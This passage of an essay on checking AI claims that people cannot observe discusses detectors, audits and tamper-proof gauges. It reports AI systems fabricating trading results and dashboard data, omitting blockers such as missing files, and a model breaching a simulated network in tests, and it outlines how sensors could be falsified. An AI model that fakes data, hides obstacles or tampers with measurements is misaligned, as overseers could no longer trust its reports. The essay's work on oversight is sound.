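Information can also affect a model's calculations without appearing in its answers, even when nobody has trained it to hide anything. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the answers of 19 models while the models were writing them. Every model assigned lower probability to the text that followed, so the change had registered in some sense. Yet almost none of the models reported that anyone had interfered. Those that mentioned something odd attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

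Most of these experiments use facts that the researchers already know, because they need the right answers to score the detectors. The vault problem concerns facts that nobody can check. A detector that works on known lies might also work on the vault problem, but the poor results on new kinds of lie are a reason to doubt it.

### Claims that only an AI can observe

An AI system may one day report something that no person has seen, using an instrument that only it can operate or interpret. In an online discussion, one participant argued that checking such knowledge would usually take much less work than acquiring it. For example, after a space probe has studied Neptune's moons, astronomers can look at them with telescopes or predict their positions from physical laws instead of sending another probe.

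Another participant replied that those methods can't confirm what the moons look like. The probe's pictures of the largest moon show black geysers and ground like the skin of a cantaloupe. People can trust the pictures because a probe can't deceive anyone, but an AI system might have its own aims and be able to lie. The same participant mentioned 'Oumuamua, an object from outside the solar system that passed the Sun and is now leaving. The longer people wait, the harder it becomes to send a probe after it. The person who had said that checking takes few resources accepted an exception for facts that become impossible to check over time.

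Independent observers can check a claim about a planet's position. In the 1840s, astronomers calculated where Neptune should be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from the calculated position. If an AI system announced a new planet, other observatories could look for it with their own telescopes, and amateurs could do the same for an announced asteroid.

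| Claim by an AI system | How others could check it | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 561 equals 3 × 11 × 17 | Multiply the numbers | None |
| Neptune has another moon at a stated position | Look with a large telescope | Little, since its orbit can be calculated |
| The largest moon has black geysers | Send another probe | Many years' delay, but still possible |
| A departing object has a certain shape | Compare independent images taken as it passed | New observations soon become impossible |
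| The pressure in a sealed tank was too high last night | Look for physical damage or an independent record | Often no evidence remains |
| The diamond is in the vault | Open the vault and test it | A later check can't show where it was yesterday |

An AI system's perfect record on claims that people can check doesn't show that it can be trusted on claims they can't. A human simulator, which gives the answers people would reach themselves, would have the same record. More reports from the same system wouldn't help much either, because the 1/m limit applies to it as to any other channel that somebody may have falsified.

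Random inspections, like those in an election audit, are more informative where a check is possible but expensive. If 10 percent of an AI system's reports on 1,000 sealed containers were false, inspectors who opened 30 containers at random would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false report. The inspectors would have to arrive before the containers or reports could be changed.

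For the tank, a simple pressure gauge with a pen and a paper drum would be enough, but people would have to install it beforehand and keep it outside the AI system's control.

### Present evidence on AI systems

AI systems have already given users false reports about work the users could have checked. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects such incidents from public sources. One AI invented profits and dates for trading-strategy tests it had never run. Another repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard, then created false data to make the repair appear to work. When challenged, it wrote that it did this "so you'd stop being angry". That explanation is also the system's own report, so it is weak evidence of why the system created the data. A collection of incidents also can't show how common they are.

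The dashboard case is a small example of measurement tampering, because the AI changed the data the user would have checked. To do the same to a large organisation's sensors, a system would usually have to get into networks its users had not given it access to.

Recent evidence suggests that some models can break into networks. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and built it with no intended way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026).

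The conditions favoured the model. The testers had turned off its safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The testers had also told it to break in, so the result shows that it could do so but not whether a model would do so unprompted. The test also did not show an AI misleading the public about the world. Anyone trying to do that would have to produce readings that agreed with one another and with every source outside the network.

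The result still matters for anyone who relies on the number of sensors. Two gauges on separate company networks look independent if breaking into each takes a skilled team several months, but less so if one model can break into both in a day. This doesn't affect instruments that aren't on any network.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two of the company's tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". On most of the company's other similar tests, the models did about as well as their predecessor, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

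When a model fails to report a problem it ran into, it can mislead people in the same way as if it had deleted readings. If it summarises readings from 30 air-quality stations without mentioning that the files from the three most polluted ones are missing, the city will look cleaner than it is. This too is far from falsifying the public's view of the world, since anyone with the original folder can count the files. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its programming tool, substantially reduced such omissions.
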